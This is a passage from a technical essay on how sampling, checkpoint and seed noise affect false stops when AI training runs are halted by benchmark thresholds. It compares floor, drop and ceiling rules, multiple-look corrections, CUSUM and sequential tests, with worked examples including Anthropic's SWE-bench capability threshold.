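Which noise is counted makes a large difference to a threshold in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The threshold uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, in which a model passes a task if its repair passes the project's tests. Anthropic selected the 45 valid tasks it estimated would take a software engineer more than an hour. It set the threshold at a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials, and reported that the model solved 21 of the 45 (46.7%). It did not state whether 21 was the ten-trial average.

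This was a capability threshold, not a rule for stopping training. It was one sign that a model might need Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under those protections anyway, so a wrong reading would have changed little in practice. The arithmetic is still the same as for a ceiling rule.

If Anthropic repeated the test with one attempt at each of 45 fresh tasks, the model would need at least 23 successes to exceed 50%. If its true rate is 46.7%, the binomial chance of that is about 33%.

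With ten attempts per task, the chance of crossing 50% depends on how difficulty varies across tasks. Miller's uniform case is close enough for a rough estimate. For fresh tasks, the variance is (1/12 + 1/60)/45, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points. The score is 3.3 points, or 0.71 standard errors, from 50%, so the chance of crossing is about 24%. If Anthropic reused the same tasks, only the 1/60 term would remain, the standard error would fall to 1.9 points, and the chance would be about 4%.

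| Chance that a repeat exceeds 50% | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 45 fresh tasks | 33% | 24% |
| The same 45 tasks | 29% | 4% |

With Wang's Beta distribution, the two figures for ten attempts would be about 27% and 2%, so the contrast does not depend much on the assumption. Ten attempts make the result on these particular tasks quite repeatable, but they give much less evidence about whether the model can solve most tasks of this kind. With fresh tasks, even unlimited attempts would leave a 22% chance of crossing.

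Anthropic's rationale supports the broad reading, because the threshold is meant to indicate that a model can "reliably complete a majority of tasks" that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. The 24% is therefore the more relevant figure, but it may be too low, because several tasks can come from the same software project, and a model that struggles with one of them may struggle with the others. The 45 tasks are also not a random sample of an entry-level engineer's work, and none of the formulas here account for the error this introduces.

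Anthropic kept a section on the hard SWE-bench tasks in its later card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, has no section under that name. In that card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is one card, for a model that was not Anthropic's strongest, so it is too early to say that fixed scores have gone out of use. But this comparison uses the gap between two models' scores instead of the gap between one model's score and a fixed number, and the two gaps have different standard errors.

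### Comparing a checkpoint with a baseline

A drop rule also relies on the difference between two checkpoints' scores. If engineers test the two on separate sets of questions, the errors are independent and the variances add up:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

In the running example, each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of 4.0 points. If the model has not changed, a rule that stops the run after a drop of more than three points still has about a 21% chance of stopping it.

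If both checkpoints answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores, and some of the error cancels:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The correlation here is between the two checkpoints' marks, question by question. At a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance when the two standard errors are equal. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

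For an unchanged model under Wang's Beta distribution, the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores is exactly 0.5 with one answer per question. The paired standard error is 2.8 points, and the chance of a false stop is about 13%. The question noise cancels, so all the remaining error comes from the answers, and averaging more answers per question reduces it. With ten answers per question at both checkpoints, the standard error is 0.9 points, and the chance of a false stop is less than one in a thousand.

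Question noise never cancels perfectly between real checkpoints, because training may make some questions easier and others harder. Wang's measurements suggest that it often cancels well. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, he found that answer noise usually exceeded question noise in paired comparisons, because models of similar overall accuracy tended to succeed on the same questions.

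On HumanEval, an unpaired comparison of models scoring near 50% needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. When two training runs that began from the same checkpoint were tested on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, question noise was about a sixth of answer noise.

Wang reports two exceptions to this pattern. Noise behaves differently on multiple-choice tests when models score close to chance, and question noise can be the larger part at low temperatures. All his data come from tests of correctness, and he did not correct for groups of related questions.

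Extra answers help much less under a floor rule than under a drop rule. A floor rule compares one score with a fixed threshold, such as 77%, so the question noise doesn't cancel as it does when a drop rule compares two scores. The choice of rule therefore affects how a developer should divide a testing budget between more questions and more answers.

### Noise from training itself

Engineers usually follow a run by plotting each checkpoint's score on the same benchmark. Wang points out that this curve doesn't show question noise, since the questions never change. A smooth curve therefore doesn't mean that the score is precise, though engineers may read it that way. A model that had stopped learning and always gave the same answers would produce a flat line, but its score could still be several points from its true accuracy.

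The curve shows answer noise mixed with checkpoint noise. Each training step changes the weights slightly, and the model gets better at some questions and worse at others. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied these changes at the Allen Institute for AI. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of models with a billion weights varied by 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints. If the 30 scores are roughly normally distributed, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

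Scores on other benchmarks varied more between checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B (32 billion weights), the standard deviation was 0.3% of the average score on HellaSwag (finishing everyday descriptions), 1.2% on MMLU and 2.4% on GSM8K (school mathematics). At an average score of 80%, those would be about 0.2, 1.0 and 1.9 points. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, the standard deviation on GSM8K was 15.3% of the average score, so a developer can't assume that the noise measured in a small trial run applies to a large one.

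Adding questions does not necessarily fix a noisy benchmark. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of their benchmarks and found that, for some, adding questions helped less after about 1,000. A synthetic benchmark with about 30,000 questions had more checkpoint noise than 300 questions from ARC-Easy. They also report that BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, has low sampling error but high checkpoint noise.

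In the running example, suppose the model's accuracy varies around 80% between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of one point. This variance also adds to the sampling variance. With 200 questions, the chance of a score below 77% rises only from 12.6% to about 14%, because the sampling error is much larger than the checkpoint noise. With 1,000 questions, it rises from 0.9% to about 3%. Checkpoint noise therefore matters little for small benchmarks but can become the main source of noise for large ones.

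Scores also vary between whole training runs, because each run starts with random weights and takes its data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A developer can therefore use late checkpoints from a single run to identify which benchmarks are likely to be unstable, without training ten models.

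Xu and colleagues found that the seed could determine whether training raised or lowered accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B with three different seeds on its own answers, keeping only those that agreed with the majority. On one set of 175 mathematics problems, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. On 60 competition problems from AIME, the changes were +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7. The model answered every problem 128 times at each evaluation, so answer noise can explain only a small part of these differences. When the model learned from a stronger model instead, its AIME score rose by 13 to 16 points with all three seeds.

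If a developer trains one large model and that run has an unlucky seed, the lost accuracy is real, so seed variation is not an error in a look. It can still lead to mistakes in planning. Someone who tried the method once, saw a gain of four points and set the floor accordingly might stop a later run that was behaving normally for that method.

### When a dip is real

If a look in the running example returns 76%, engineers can repeat parts of the test to find out what caused the dip. They can first ask the same checkpoint the same questions again. If the score recovers, answer noise was probably to blame. If it stays low, they can try fresh questions from the same population, where a recovery would suggest question noise. If the score is low on those as well, this checkpoint really is worse, and the scores of neighbouring checkpoints will show whether the decline has lasted. Each repeat is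 itself a noisy measurement, so with small benchmarks the cause will often remain unclear.

A dip that lasts for one checkpoint is hard to classify. If the checkpoint's true accuracy is below 77%, the stop is not false, even if accuracy would have recovered a thousand steps later. Whether the rule should catch the dip depends on how the checkpoint will be used. If training will continue and nobody will use those weights, stopping gains little and the dip is best treated as noise. If the developer is about to release that checkpoint, the rule should catch the dip because users would otherwise get the worse model.

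Under a ceiling rule, even a short-lived rise should count as real, because a thief could steal the weights from that point in training. Anthropic took a similar view with Opus 4.5. It tested several snapshots from training, included all their scores in its assessment, and reported the highest score for many dangerous abilities. Like a best-so-far baseline, the highest score tends to be too high, but for a dangerous ability this errs on the side of caution.

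Averaging several checkpoints smooths out short-lived changes in score. Heineman and colleagues tested whether small models could predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging the final checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of their 30 tasks. However, averaging also delays a stop rule. If a model suddenly falls from 80% to 75% and stays there, then, ignoring sampling error, a five-checkpoint average will be exactly 77% at the third checkpoint after the fall and drop below that only at the fourth.

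Some failures are too abrupt for that. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for agreeing with its own majority answer. The model collapsed into endless repetition within three updates with all three seeds. In one run, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96% between two evaluations. Meanwhile, the majority answers used as the reward became more accurate, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

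A model can also lose the ability to solve some problems while its average score rises. In another run, Xu and colleagues trained the model on its own solutions that reached the correct answer, and its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Yet 106 of 1,163 problems went from solved to unsolved, compared with about 8 in the same test of a model that had not trained at all. A floor rule on average accuracy would not have detected this loss. To catch it, a developer would have to compare results problem by problem or set separate floors for the skills that matter most.

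## How false stops add up over repeated evaluations

A training run is usually evaluated many times. Heineman and colleagues, for example, evaluated the last 30 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model, saved 1,000 training steps apart. A stop rule applied at each of those checkpoints would have had 30 chances to stop the run by mistake. The run-wide false-stop rate, F, is the probability of at least one mistaken stop in K evaluations.

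### Independent looks

If the errors at different looks are independent, a healthy run survives K looks with probability (1 − a) multiplied by itself K times, so

F = 1 − (1 − a)^K

With 200 questions, the probability a of a false stop at each look is 12.6%. The model in the running example passes one look with probability 0.874 and all 20 looks with probability 0.874^20, or about 7%. The other 93% of runs stop by mistake, although the model's true accuracy stays at 80%.

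A similar argument gives W, the average number of looks up to and including the first false stop. The engineers make at least one look. With probability 1 − a, the rule doesn't stop the run at that look, and they make another W looks on average. So W = 1 + (1 − a)W, which gives W = 1/a.

| Questions (n) | Per-look chance (a) | Average wait | F over 20 independent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.9% | 3.5 looks | 99.9% |
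| 200 | 12.6% | 7.9 looks | 93% |
| 500 | 4.3% | 23 looks | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.88% | 114 looks | 16% |

The average wait before a false stop makes a rule seem safer than it is, because a few very long waits raise the average. With a 1,000-question benchmark, half of all healthy runs would have been stopped by the 79th evaluation, and nearly two-thirds by the 114th, which is the average wait.

When a is small, F is close to K × a. It never exceeds K × a, even if the looks are not independent. With 1,000 questions and 20 looks, K × a is 17.6% and F is 16.2%.

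The looks are independent only if each one uses new questions and new answers, and if checkpoint noise is unrelated from one look to the next. Twenty looks with 200 questions each would use 4,000 questions. A developer with that many would do better to ask all of them at every look, if it could afford to generate the answers, because the chance of a false stop at each look, *a*, would then be roughly one in a million.

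Engineers nearly always reuse one fixed evaluation set. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accept the usual reason, that methods should be compared on the same examples, but object that a score on one test set gives only limited information about new data. When they resampled the data on three classification tasks, the spread of scores roughly matched the binomial formula.

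### The same questions at every look

With a fixed set, the question noise is the same at every look, and only the answer noise and checkpoint noise are new. Let ρ be the share of a score's variance that is common to all looks. Measured in standard errors, the error at look k is then

√ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × Z_k

where S is the common part, Z_k is the new part, and all of them are independent draws from a standard normal curve. A floor rule fires when this error falls below −c, where c is the distance from the true accuracy to the threshold in standard errors.

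Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, derive the chance of at least one false alarm in this situation. Suppose first that S is known. Look k stays silent if Z_k is above −(c + √ρ × S)/√(1 − ρ), which has probability Φ((c + √ρ × S)/√(1 − ρ)), where Φ(x) is the area under the normal curve to the left of x. With S fixed, the looks are independent, so the chance that all K stay silent is this probability to the power K. Since S is in fact unknown, the last step is to average over its possible values:

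F = 1 − average over S of [Φ((c + √ρ × S)/√(1 − ρ))]^K

Suppose a = 5%, so that c is 1.645, and half the variance is shared. If S is 0, the questions are of typical difficulty, and the chance of no false stop is 99% for one evaluation and 90% for ten. If S is −1, the questions are somewhat too hard, and those chances fall to 91% and 38%. Averaged over all values of S, the chance of no false stop in ten evaluations is 75%, so F is 25%.

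| Share of variance common to all looks | F for a = 5% and K = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One third | 30% |
| Half | 25% |
| Three quarters | 17% |
| All | 5% |

In the last row, ten looks are no riskier than one, because every look returns the same score.

Reading values off a straight line between the first and last rows slightly understates the risk when there are few looks. With ten looks and half the variance shared, the line gives 22.6% and the formula gives 24.7%. Simulations in *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal* (Das and Bhandari, 2020) also showed the curve bending above the line when there are few tests. Das and Bhandari proved that F lies on or below the line when the number of tests is very large. They simulated 10,000 tests with a threshold strict enough to keep the overall rate near 5%. A correlation of one half cut that rate from 4.9% to 1.2%, while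 the line would suggest about 2.5%.

ρ depends on the model and the benchmark. Question noise makes up half the variance under Wang's Beta distribution with one answer per question, and a third in Miller's uniform case. In the running example, sharing half the variance lowers the false-stop rate over 20 looks from 93% to about 58% with 200 questions, from 59% to 31% with 500, and from 16% to 9% with 1,000.

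Averaging several answers per question reduces the chance of a false stop more over the whole run than at a single look. With 200 questions and ten answers to each, the chance at a single look, a, falls from 12.6% to about 8%, while the chance of at least one false stop in 20 looks, F, falls from 58% to about 18%. Most of the remaining error comes from the questions, which are the same at every look, so later looks add few new chances of a false stop.

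Checkpoint noise makes false stops add up over repeated looks, because it is new at each look. With 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of one point between checkpoints raises the probability of a false stop at a single look (a) only from 0.9% to about 3%, but it raises the probability of at least one false stop over 20 looks (F) from 9% to about 31%.

### Lucky and unlucky question sets

The 58% false-stop rate for 200 questions is an average over all the question sets the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one set, and the false-stop rate for that set is likely to be very different.

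Under Wang's distribution, the average score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% varies across sets of 200 questions with a standard deviation of two points. On any one set, answer noise also moves the score by about two points between evaluations. The table shows roughly what happens to a healthy run on five possible sets.

| Model's average score on the set | Chance of a stop at one look | Average wait | F over 20 looks |
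|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 65% | 1.5 looks | Nearly 100% |
| 78% | 27% | 3.8 looks | 99.8% |
| 80% | 5% | 19 looks | 66% |
| 82% | 0.4% | 230 looks | 8% |
| 84% | 0.01% | Thousands of looks | 0.3% |

About one set in six is hard enough to lower the average score to 78% or less, and with such a set the rule stops nearly every healthy run. Another one in six is easy enough to raise the average to 82% or more, which makes false stops uncommon but also hides real declines.

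False stops therefore cluster by benchmark. If a healthy run stops by mistake, a second healthy run tested on the same questions has about an 83% chance of doing so too. If the first run gets through all 20 looks, the second has about a 24% chance of stopping by mistake. A developer who tries a stop rule on one small run and sees no false stops has learned something about that set of questions, but much less about how the rule would behave with another set of the same size.

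You can't tell from the training curve which row of the table applies, because the curve leaves out question noise. In Wang's comparison of two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, one stayed ahead at every step. Yet when he redrew the 500 test tasks separately for each run, the order often reversed. The lead became clearly significant, at 3.5 standard errors, only after he compared the runs task by task and averaged over five consecutive checkpoints.

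### A baseline measured once

Under a drop rule, looks can share an error even if each one uses new questions, because an error in the baseline shifts every later comparison in the same direction.

Suppose the baseline and each look use separate sets of 200 questions. All the scores are then equally noisy, so half the variance of each difference comes from the baseline, and the same formula applies with ρ = 1/2. For a rule that stops after a drop of more than three points, the 21% chance of a false stop at one look rises to about 74% over 20 looks. Treating the looks as independent would give 99%.

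If the baseline and the looks use the same 200 questions, the only noise the looks share is the answer noise in the baseline. The 13% chance of a false stop at one look therefore grows to 58% over 20 looks, much as it does under the floor rule. With ten answers per question at the baseline and at every look, the chance of a false stop over the whole run is below 1%.

Improving only the baseline is not enough. If engineers averaged enough answers to remove all answer noise from the baseline, but still took one answer per question at later looks, the per-look chance would fall to 5%, yet F would rise from 58% to about 66%. A precise baseline eliminates both the unluckily high values that stop nearly every run and the low values that would have protected a run from false stops.

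A baseline set to the best score so far becomes more inflated as the run goes on. With 200 fixed questions and a healthy model, the best of ten scores is on average 3.1 points above the model's average on those questions. At that point, an ordinary score would fall more than three points below the baseline about half the time.

### When true accuracy moves

So far the model has stayed at 80%, but in a real run its accuracy changes, and so does the chance of a false stop at each look. If a_k is the chance at look k, then for independent looks

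F = 1 − (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)…(1 − a_K)

A hypothetical model starts at 86% on arithmetic, drops to 80% while training on legal documents, and then partly recovers. Its accuracy stays above 77% throughout, so any stop would be false. With 200 questions, the chance of a false stop adds up over the 20 evaluations as follows.

| True accuracy | Number of looks | Chance of a stop at each | Chance of at least one stop in the group |
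|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 8 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 84% | 4 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 82% | 6 | 3.0% | 17% |
| 80% | 2 | 12.6% | 24% |

The chance of at least one false stop during the run is about 37%, compared with 93% for a model whose accuracy stays at 80%. The risk is highest at the two evaluations at the bottom of the dip, and 12 of the 20 evaluations add almost none. A developer who used the average accuracy of 83.8% in the formula for a model with constant accuracy would get 9%, about a quarter of the true figure.

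A developer can learn little about the risk of a false stop from the number of evaluations without some idea of the model's true accuracy at each one. At a true accuracy of 78%, each evaluation has a 33% chance of stopping the run, and five would stop it about 86% of the time. At a true accuracy of 86%, a hundred evaluations would stop it only about 2% of the time.

Under a ceiling rule, the risk of a false stop usually comes late in training. A model that can do almost none of the hazardous tasks is very unlikely to cross the threshold by luck, so frequent early evaluations add little risk. False stops become likely as the model's ability approaches the threshold, which is also when the developer has the most reason to evaluate it.

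### Several benchmarks at once

If a low score on any of B benchmarks stops the run, and all the errors are independent, each look gives B chances of a false stop:

F = 1 − (1 − a)^(B × K)

With one benchmark of 1,000 questions, the probability of at least one false stop (F) over 20 evaluations is 16%. With eight such benchmarks, and the model three points above the threshold on each, F rises to 76%. If each benchmark uses the same questions every time, and half its variance is shared between evaluations, F falls to 9% for one benchmark and about 55% for all eight.

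Adding a benchmark raises the chance of a false stop, F, more than adding the same number of looks at an old one. Repeated looks at an old benchmark share the same question noise, so part of their error is the same each time. A new benchmark has different questions, and their noise can cause a false stop even when the old benchmark's does not. If F starts at 9%, doubling the looks from 20 to 40 raises it to about 14%, while adding a second benchmark raises it to about 18%.

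Scores on different benchmarks can still be correlated because they all come from the same checkpoint, so a brief dip in the model's performance may lower several of them together. This correlation makes the run-wide rate of false stops lower than it would be if the scores were independent. The correlation is probably stronger among benchmarks that test nearly the same skill than among benchmarks that cover arithmetic, biology and programming.

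### Why error rates from clinical trials do not carry over

Medical researchers faced a similar problem decades ago because they often check a trial's results while patients are still joining. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed results during the trial. Of the 38 trials with a response about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

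In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated testing raises the chance of a false finding for binomial, normal and exponential data. They assumed that researchers test all the data collected so far at the usual 5% level at every look. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, the overall error rate they found was 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Pocock gives 19% for ten looks. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson with bringing the problem to ordinary clinicians in a two-page note that put the figure for ten looks at nearly 20%.

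These rates are much lower than those for independent looks, and also lower than those for a fixed benchmark with half its variance shared.

| Looks, each with a 5% chance of error | Accumulating trial data | Fixed questions, half the variance shared | Fresh questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 25% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 34% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 56% | 99% |

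The trial rates, which are for two-sided tests, grow slowly because each look reuses the data from every earlier look. With ten equally spaced looks, nine-tenths of the patients in the tenth analysis were already in the ninth. The results of those two looks have a correlation of about 0.95, so the tenth adds little further chance of a false positive. The results of the first and tenth looks have a correlation of only about 0.32.

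Pooling old and new data makes sense in a clinical trial because the treatments stay the same. A model's weights change between evaluations, so answers from an earlier checkpoint describe a different model. Pooling them would estimate the average accuracy of all the checkpoints so far, and older, higher scores would make a recent decline look smaller. Engineers therefore discard the old answers. As a result, the twentieth evaluation on a 200-question benchmark is no more precise than the first, whereas the twentieth analysis of a trial draws on 20 times as many patients as the first.

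Sampling error also lasts longer on a fixed benchmark than in a clinical trial. If a benchmark's questions happen to be too hard, the error persists for the whole run because every evaluation uses the same questions. In a trial, later patients gradually correct the average if the first ones happen to respond unusually well.

The trial figures do apply when engineers test a single checkpoint on successive batches of new questions, recomputing the score over all the answers so far. If they checked after each of five equal batches, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, they would have about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

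## Rules that keep false stops rare

With 200 questions and 20 looks, the 77% rule stops 93% of healthy runs if every look uses new questions, and 58% if every look uses the same ones. A developer who will accept stopping no more than 5% of healthy runs has to change the rule, and every change requires extra questions or slows detection. A fall in true accuracy from 80% to 74% is a suitable test case for comparing these changes. The original rule catches that fall 81% of the time at a single look.

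### Stricter thresholds

The simplest change is to lower the threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted run-wide rate equally among the looks:

a = F/K

For F = 5% and 20 looks, a is 0.25%. The guarantee holds however the looks are related, because F can't exceed the sum of the per-look chances. The Šidák correction instead solves the formula for independent looks:

a = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/K)

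This gives 0.256%, so the two corrections barely differ here. Either one puts the threshold about 2.8 standard errors below the true accuracy, compared with 1.06 for the original rule. On 200 questions, the run now stops at 143 or fewer correct answers (71.5%), and F is 4.9% if the looks are independent.

If true accuracy falls to 74%, the rule has only a 23% chance of detecting the drop at a single look. With new questions at each look, it takes 4.3 looks on average to stop the run. The developer could instead keep the 77% threshold and buy a larger benchmark.

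The 5% also depends on what counts as healthy. If the model settles at 78%, still above the developer's floor, each look has about a 1.9% chance of stopping the run, and 20 looks together have a 31% chance.

Bonferroni's argument requires only that the chances of a false stop at each look add up to 5%, so the developer can divide them unevenly and give more to the looks that follow a risky change, such as a switch to new training data. Uneven shares also help when nobody knows how many looks there will be. If look k gets 5% × 6/(π²k²), the total never exceeds 5%, however long the run lasts. But the first look gets 3% and the twentieth less than 0.01%, so the rule has very little power late in training.

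Both corrections are stricter than necessary when looks share questions. With one answer per question and half the variance shared, the 143-answer threshold gives an F of about 3.3%. The developer could raise it by only one answer, to 144, and keep F at about 5%. The corrections are further off when the developer averages ten answers per question, because the looks then share about 91% of their variance. The Šidák threshold would be 74.1%, with an F of about 1%, although 75.5% would be strict enough. To raise the threshold safely, the developer needs a good estimate of how much variance the looks share.

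### Confirming a crossing

Another approach is to keep the 77% threshold but stop only if the model also scores below it on a second test. In the running example, a healthy model scores below 77% on two independent tests with probability 0.126 × 0.126, or 1.6%. Engineers run the second test only when the first score is below 77%. For a healthy model this happens at about one look in eight, so a 200-question retest adds about 25 questions per look on average.

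This calculation holds only if the retest uses different questions, because reusing the same ones keeps the question noise. When question noise and answer noise are equal, 36% of false crossings happen again on the same questions, compared with 13% on new ones. With ten answers per question, nearly all the noise comes from the questions, and about two-thirds of false crossings happen again when the questions are reused. The chance of a false stop at each look then falls only from 8% to 5%, whereas a retest on 200 new questions would lower it to about 0.6%.

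A developer can therefore hold some questions in reserve. The figures in the table apply to a main benchmark that stays fixed for 20 looks, with one answer per question.

| Retest after a score below 77% | False stop at one look | F over 20 looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 58% |
| The same 200 questions | 4.5% | 26% |
| A fixed reserve of 200 questions | 1.6% | 16% |
| 200 new questions at every retest | 1.6% | 22% |

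A fixed reserve gives a lower F than new questions because its sampling error also persists from one retest to the next. If the reserve happens to be easy, it repeatedly blocks false stops, whereas new questions risk being unusually hard at every retest. But an easy reserve also repeatedly blocks true stops.

None of these retests brings F down to 5%, so a developer would have to combine them with a stricter threshold or more questions. Confirmation also causes more missed stops, because both tests must detect the decline. When the retest uses reserve questions, the chance of detecting a fall to 74% at one look drops from 81% to 66%.

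Retesting the same checkpoint can't remove checkpoint noise. Engineers can instead wait for the next checkpoint and stop only after two successive crossings, which needs no extra questions but delays every stop by at least one look. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek-V4 models for operations research, describes an informal version of this rule. Every 500 steps, the developers logged metrics that included a code-quality score on 200 held-out Python problems. A persistent decline in that score could prompt them to pause the specialised training and inspect recent data, but the dashboard couldn't stop training automatically.

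### Pooling scores over time

Waiting for two crossings ignores how far each score falls below the threshold, so a score of 76.5% counts as much as one of 70%. A moving average takes the size of each shortfall into account. If engineers average the last five looks, each on 200 new questions, the average is as precise as one score on 1,000 questions and has a 0.9% chance of being below 77% by bad luck. If every look uses the same questions, averaging doesn't remove the noise from the choice of questions, and the chance is still about 8%.

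A five-look average reacts slowly because old scores count as much as new ones. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) reduces the weight of each score as it ages:

new average = λ × new score + (1 − λ) × old average

An exponentially weighted moving average with λ = 0.4 eventually has half the standard error of a single score, provided every look uses new questions. If the score falls from 80% to 74%, then ignoring sampling error, this average drops below 77% at the second look after the fall, one look sooner than the five-look average.

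Page's cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, has no fixed window. For a floor rule, the developer picks a reference value r halfway between the healthy accuracy and the accuracy the rule should detect, here 77%. After each look, the chart adds the shortfall from r to a running total C and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

C_k = max(0, C_(k−1) + r − score_k)

The rule stops the run when C passes a limit h. In the trace below, h is 6 points, and the model is healthy for three looks before its true accuracy falls to 74%.

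| Look | Score | r − score | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | −4.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 75.5% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 79.0% | −2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 76.0% | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 73.5% | +3.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 74.5% | +2.5 | 7.0 (fires) |

The original rule would have stopped this run at the second look, while it was still healthy, whereas the 71.5% threshold would not have stopped it at any of the first six looks.

The limit h sets the balance between false alarms and delay. With new questions at every look, a healthy model triggers a false alarm after about 200 looks on average if h is 5 points, and after about 400 if h is 6. Each extra point roughly doubles the time to a false alarm but adds only about a third of a look to the time needed to detect a fall to 74%. This favorable trade-off is why CUSUM charts suit small, lasting declines.

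The table compares the rules on 200 questions with one answer each. The last column assumes new questions at every look.

| Rule | F over 20 looks, new questions | F over 20 looks, same questions | Average looks to catch a fall to 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score below 77% | 93% | 58% | 1.2 |
| Score below 77%, confirmed on new reserve questions | 27% | 22% | 1.5 |
| Two successive scores below 77% | 24% | 24% | 2.7 |
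| One score of 71.5% or lower | 4.9% | 3.3% | 4.3 |
| CUSUM with r = 77% and h = 6 | 5% | 10% | 2.8 |

With new questions at each look, the CUSUM chart has about the same F as the strict threshold and detects the decline 1.5 looks sooner. With a fixed benchmark, its F doubles, because a question set that is too hard produces the same error at every look and the chart adds these errors up. The developer can reduce this effect by setting r relative to the model's own average on the same questions over several early looks, which turns the chart into a kind of drop rule. The chart is also more likely to stop a run after a small, acceptable decline. If the model settles at 78%, the chart stops about half of runs within 20 looks.

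Results from real training runs are less encouraging. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small image models that often lost part of what they had learned. He ran CUSUM, EWMA and a related method on eleven signals that engineers can track without labelled data, such as the training loss. Even the best combination, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the start of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases, and it also gave some false alarms. Most of the signals kept improving while the models got worse, so the charts had little to detect. A benchmark score measures the ability more directly and should work better, but a chart still can't detect damage that doesn't affect the score.

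### Testing one checkpoint until the result is clear

The rules above all use a fixed number of benchmark questions at each look. With a sequential test, engineers give a checkpoint a few questions at a time and stop testing it once the answers are clear enough to decide.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, compares two hypotheses, which in the running example are a true accuracy of 80% and one of 74%. After each answer, engineers update the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the answers so far if accuracy is 74%, divided by their probability if it is 80%. A right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.74/0.80, or 0.925, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.26/0.20, or 1.3.

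The test has two boundaries. If the developer will accept a 5% chance of a false stop and a 10% chance of a missed one, they are

upper boundary = (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18

lower boundary = 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.105

The run stops if the ratio reaches 18 and continues if it drops to 0.105. In between, engineers ask the model another question. Suppose 38 of the first 50 answers are right. The ratio is 0.925^38 × 1.3^12, or 1.20, so the answers barely favour either hypothesis. Another wrong answer would raise the ratio to 1.57, and another right one would lower it to 1.11. At the hundredth question, the ratio reaches the upper boundary if at least 32 answers are wrong and the lower one if 16 or fewer are.

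The test needs about 200 questions on average if true accuracy is 80% and about 225 if it is 74%. A fixed-size test with the same two error rates needs about 415. If true accuracy is 77%, the average rises to about 320, only about a quarter fewer than the fixed-size test, and some runs of the test need many more than 320.

A developer who cares only about detecting damage can drop the lower boundary. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, did this for a set of machines, each with an unknown probability of working safely. Their test keeps sampling a machine unless the ratio reaches 1/a, which is 20 for a 5% error rate, and then discards it. They proved that a machine at or below the lower accuracy is certain to be discarded eventually, while one at or above the higher accuracy has at least a 95% chance of never being discarded. In the running example,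 the test fires after t questions if at least 8.8 + 0.229t answers are wrong, so 55 wrong answers would be enough on 200 questions.

Checking after every answer is awkward when a server processes questions in batches. Group-sequential tests, a standard tool in clinical trials, fix a small number of checks in advance and adjust the boundary to keep the total error rate at its target. Pocock's boundary uses the same number of standard errors at every check, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts much higher and falls at later checks. For five batches of 200 questions and a 5% chance of falsely stopping a checkpoint whose true score is 80%, the run stops if the score over all answers so far is below these values:

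| Questions so far | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| 400 | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| 600 | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| 800 | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.3% | 77.8% |

A single test on all 1,000 questions would use a cutoff of 77.9%, so the O'Brien-Fleming boundary loses almost no power if testing goes to the end. However, it stops a checkpoint at 74% after the first batch only about 5% of the time, compared with nearly half the time for Pocock's boundary. Pocock's boundary therefore suits a developer who expects large declines and wants to catch them with few questions.

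### Tests that allow a stop at any time

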